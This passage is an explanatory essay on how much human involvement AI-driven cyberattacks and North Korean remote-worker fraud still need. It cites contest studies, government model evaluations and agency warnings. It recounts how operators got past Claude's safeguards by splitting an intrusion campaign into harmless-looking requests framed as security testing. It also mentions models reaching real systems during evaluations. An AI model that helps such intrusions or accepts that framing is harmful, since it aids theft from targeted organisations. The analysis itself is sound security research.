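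Both views could be right. Someone who types one sentence on Monday and collects stolen data on Friday is part of the attack, but the network's owner never interacts with them. A check can only test for a person at a step where a person is needed. The person's contribution is P − A, in the notation used earlier for uplift, where P is the success rate of the pair and A is the success rate of the AI alone. This difference can be zero even if the person worked throughout the attack.

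### The players who carried messages

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) observed people and models working together in a live 24-hour contest on a university campus. The contest had 17 new challenges worth 7,700 points. Each required players to find a weakness in a program or file and recover a hidden string, the "flag". Of the 95 players, 41 joined the study and got an assistant that ran 2025 Claude models, such as Sonnet 4.5.

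Before the contest, 80% of players expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but their most common approach was to hand it the whole challenge, often with an instruction like "solve this". They delegated larger tasks as the contest went on, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the commands the assistant suggested. The median time between a suggestion and the player's report of the result was 23 seconds, which leaves little time for thought. The author of the challenges reviewed some of the logs and concluded that players were acting as an interface between the AI and the computer. This reverses the TaskRabbit case, in which a program relayed a puzzle to a person.

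The researchers also ran four agent programs, each with three models and no human help. The best scored 4,900 points in about four hours of running time, cost roughly $96 in fees, and would have come second among the human teams. Two others would have come third and fifth.

This comparison favours the agents somewhat. They had their own scoreboard and up to three attempts at each challenge. Most of the people were undergraduates, and 17 of the 41 were in their first such contest. One human team still beat every agent, and people solved more of the reverse-engineering challenges, where the solver has to work out what a finished program does. Players with more experience of using AI for security succeeded at 62% of their tasks, against 27% for those with little, and the strongest players gave the model hypotheses and observations it would otherwise have lacked. So P − A was probably positive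 for a few experts and negative for many others, who would have scored more by letting an agent work alone.

### A network with no planted way in

A newer test used much stronger models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to test whether a model could break in when nobody had deliberately left it a route. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design went through threat modelling and a security review, as a careful company's would.

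AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, because an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, the best result on an easier network was Claude Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts, according to AISI.

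A model that succeeds only 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of twelve successes in a row (0.78¹²). The test conditions limit the result more than the sample size does. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than intended. Every run also attacked the same network, so the result is much stronger evidence of how reliably the models could break into that network than of how many others they could enter.

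*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is an evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous abilities, and includes tests on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the challenges rated Easy and 39% of those rated Hard, but none of those rated Elite.

Together, the two tests are strong evidence that a model can carry out every technical step of an attack on a reasonably secure but undefended network, as the first view predicted. Neither test shows why someone would choose a target or what they would do with it, because the evaluators had already made those decisions.

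### Four to six decisions

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve moving from scouting a target to attacking it, or to decide which data to take.

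The human operators also knew the overall plan, which they hid from Claude by splitting the work into requests that each looked harmless and presenting it as legitimate security testing. Claude's safeguards evaluated the requests but not the purpose that connected them.

Palo Alto Networks, which sells network defences, goes further than Anthropic in its account of the same campaign. Its *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* describes an adversary that no longer needs a human to connect pieces of information. But Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that didn't work or secrets that were already public, so someone had to check its claims. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

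The human share of the work is a poor measure of how much an attack needs a person. Five decisions among a thousand actions are only 0.5% of the total, but if all five are necessary, the campaign stops when nobody makes one of them. As the human share falls, though, one person can run more attacks. Suppose each decision takes 20 minutes. With five decisions per campaign, a person working eight hours can direct nearly five campaigns a day. If the only decision left is setting the goal, the same person can start 24 a day, five times as many, and each one still involves a human.

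The warnings of late 2026 describe growth of this kind. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency was referring to software that takes a goal from its operator, splits it into steps and carries them out. It found no new weaknesses being exploited, said the activity was noisy and therefore easy to detect, and thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of it.

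On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described a shift since at least October towards "largely automated cyberattacks" on government, law enforcement and other critical sectors. (The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because of an executive order.) In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the runs, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). In one of those campaigns, a group based in China targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine.

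The evidence behind these warnings is thin in places. The FBI did not say how many incidents there were. It also named no culprits and announced no arrests, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The US cyber agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents but did not distinguish attempts from successful break-ins.

In May 2025 NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and said that skilled people would have to stay in the loop. As far as anyone has documented, people are still in the loop, but they may not need to be skilled. In a November alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI says that ARTEX, an open-source tool built for testing a network's defences, lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against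 many targets at once. Some attackers using ARTEX gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

AI models have also reached real systems without an attacker directing them. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did so over the summer during security evaluations. People had started those tests, so in a loose sense someone had set a goal. But nobody meant to steal anything, and a defender who looked for a thief would have found a research team. The claim that a person is behind every attack is therefore true of crime and espionage but not of accidents, which network owners must also withstand.

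### What speed does to the defender's own people

Much of the FBI's advice applies whichever view is right. It wants core containment steps, such as cancelling a stolen password or cutting off an infected computer, to happen automatically, with staff reviewing them afterwards. It also says a company's AI tools that read material from outside, such as invoices, should not be able to make payments or change records without human validation.

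The first recommendation has a person review the action afterwards, while the second requires approval beforehand, apparently because some mistakes are easier to undo than others. Reconnecting a computer that software cut off by mistake takes minutes, but a payment may be gone for good. However, the second recommendation relies on the reviewer paying attention, which the trials of human approval give good reason to doubt.

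The FBI also warns that attackers are taking over service accounts and other identities that belong to programs. Nobody expects a human at such an account, so checking for one would be useless. The FBI recommends credentials that expire quickly and allow only a specific task, much like the delegation tokens that South and colleagues proposed for agents.

### An employee assembled from parts

Remote-worker fraud is the clearest case of a hybrid adversary built to pass the checks it faces. North Korea places people in technology jobs at foreign companies under false identities and takes their wages. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes* (2026) reports that the schemes in its latest cases affected more than 70 American companies.

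Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, reports that in September agents targeted more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. An employer had sent each worker a laptop, someone in the United States kept it running, and the worker used it from abroad. Prosecutors also accuse two Americans of helping a group of North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies, using stolen or purchased identities. Otto (2026), in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*, treats the searches and the charges as one operation, but the Justice Department did not answer when Greig asked whether they were linked.

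The $3 million from 70 companies averages about $43,000 per company, or five months of a $100,000 salary. If that is typical, the workers did their jobs well enough to keep them for some time.

Other cases show how people passed identity checks on video. KnowBe4, an American security-training company, disclosed in 2024 that it had interviewed a new engineer by video four times and found that the face matched the photograph on the application. The photograph was a stock picture altered with AI, and the identity belonged to a real American. In a Maryland case, the accomplice used his own name and face to get jobs at 13 or more companies between 2021 and 2024, then had people overseas do the work. He passed one employer's on-camera passport check because the passport was his own.

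Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operatives were using Claude in job interviews and to do the work once hired. Some apparently could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it, yet they passed technical interviews and kept their jobs.

| Part | Who or what supplied it | Check it satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Document | An American whose identity was stolen, bought or lent | Background check |
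| Face | The operative, with an altered photograph, or a paid American | Video interview |
| Device location | An American who kept the laptop at home | Delivery to a US address and login from a US connection |
| Interview answers | The operative, with a language model's help | Technical interview and coding test |
| Daily work | The operative or others abroad, with a language model's help | The manager's review |

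The rows come from several cases, and no single applicant is known to have used every method in the table. In each row, the check could work as designed. The identity was real, the face matched the picture, the laptop was in the right country and the code ran. The employer assumed, without testing it, that all of these belonged to one person.

The keystroke delay that exposed Amazon's worker connected two of the parts, the laptop and the person doing the work. Requiring a new employee to collect the laptop in person, with a passport, would connect the body, the document and the device. That check would not have stopped the man in Maryland, who could have collected the laptop himself and then handed it over.

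### Does the human part shrink to what the checks demand?

The table suggests that better language models could take over the interview answers and the daily work, both of which models already help with. Software can also generate a face on a video call. Humans would still have to provide what employers or banks insist on, such as a person at an address, a legal identity and an account to receive the wages. The people who hosted the laptops only needed to know how to keep them switched on.

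The prediction fits this kind of fraud fairly well, though an attacker can use a legal identity without its owner taking part. The owners of stolen identities contributed only their records and probably did not know it. A stolen identity resembles the long-used accounts that got agents past reCAPTCHA v3, since a human once produced both and someone else can now use them.

The need to pass checks doesn't explain well why people take part in intrusions. People chose the target and approved the theft of data, though no check on the company's network required a person to do either. They may have done so because the model made mistakes, in which case their part should shrink as models improve. Or they may have wanted control over an operation that could start a diplomatic crisis. A better model would not change that, since even an intelligence service that trusts its software completely may want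 an officer to decide which foreign ministry to break into.

Cost also complicates the answer, as it did for solver services. A government with thousands of trained workers and few other ways to earn dollars may keep using them even if a model could do the whole job. Attackers will drop the human from a step when the machine is both good enough and cheaper, which may be years after the first successful demonstration.

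Checks also change. If employers start requiring office visits, the human part of the fraud will grow, because someone will have to make the trip.

### Data that would settle it

For remote-worker fraud, the most useful number is how many jobs each operative holds. Suppose seized devices show that ten operatives held 20 jobs in 2025 and 100 in 2027. The labour per job would have fallen by four-fifths, and if each job still used a separate identity and laptop to pass the checks, that would match the prediction. If the number of jobs per operative hardly changed while models improved greatly, that would be evidence against the prediction. Published figures cover laptops, companies and dollars, but not the number of operatives.

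For intrusions, investigators would need to record how often a person intervened in each campaign, when, and whether it changed anything. Developers can do this for attacks that use their own models, as Anthropic did, because they can read the instructions. A target sees only the traffic arriving on its network and can seldom tell whether a person approved the last step. This will therefore become harder as attackers move to models they run themselves, and the NCSC already blames cheap open models for part of the rise. AISI reported earlier in 2026 that the best open models were catching up with the leading commercial ones, which had been 6 to 10 months ahead in its 2025 evaluations.

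An experiment could measure P − A directly by giving the same targets to a model alone, to novices with the model and to experts with the model. Zero Energy is too easy for this purpose, because a person can't add anything when the model already succeeds every time. Irregular's Elite challenges would be better. If experts working with GPT-6 Astra can solve some of them, skilled people still matter for the hardest attacks. If they can't, the experiment would have to wait for a stronger model. It should also include live defenders, because people may contribute most when reacting to an opponent.
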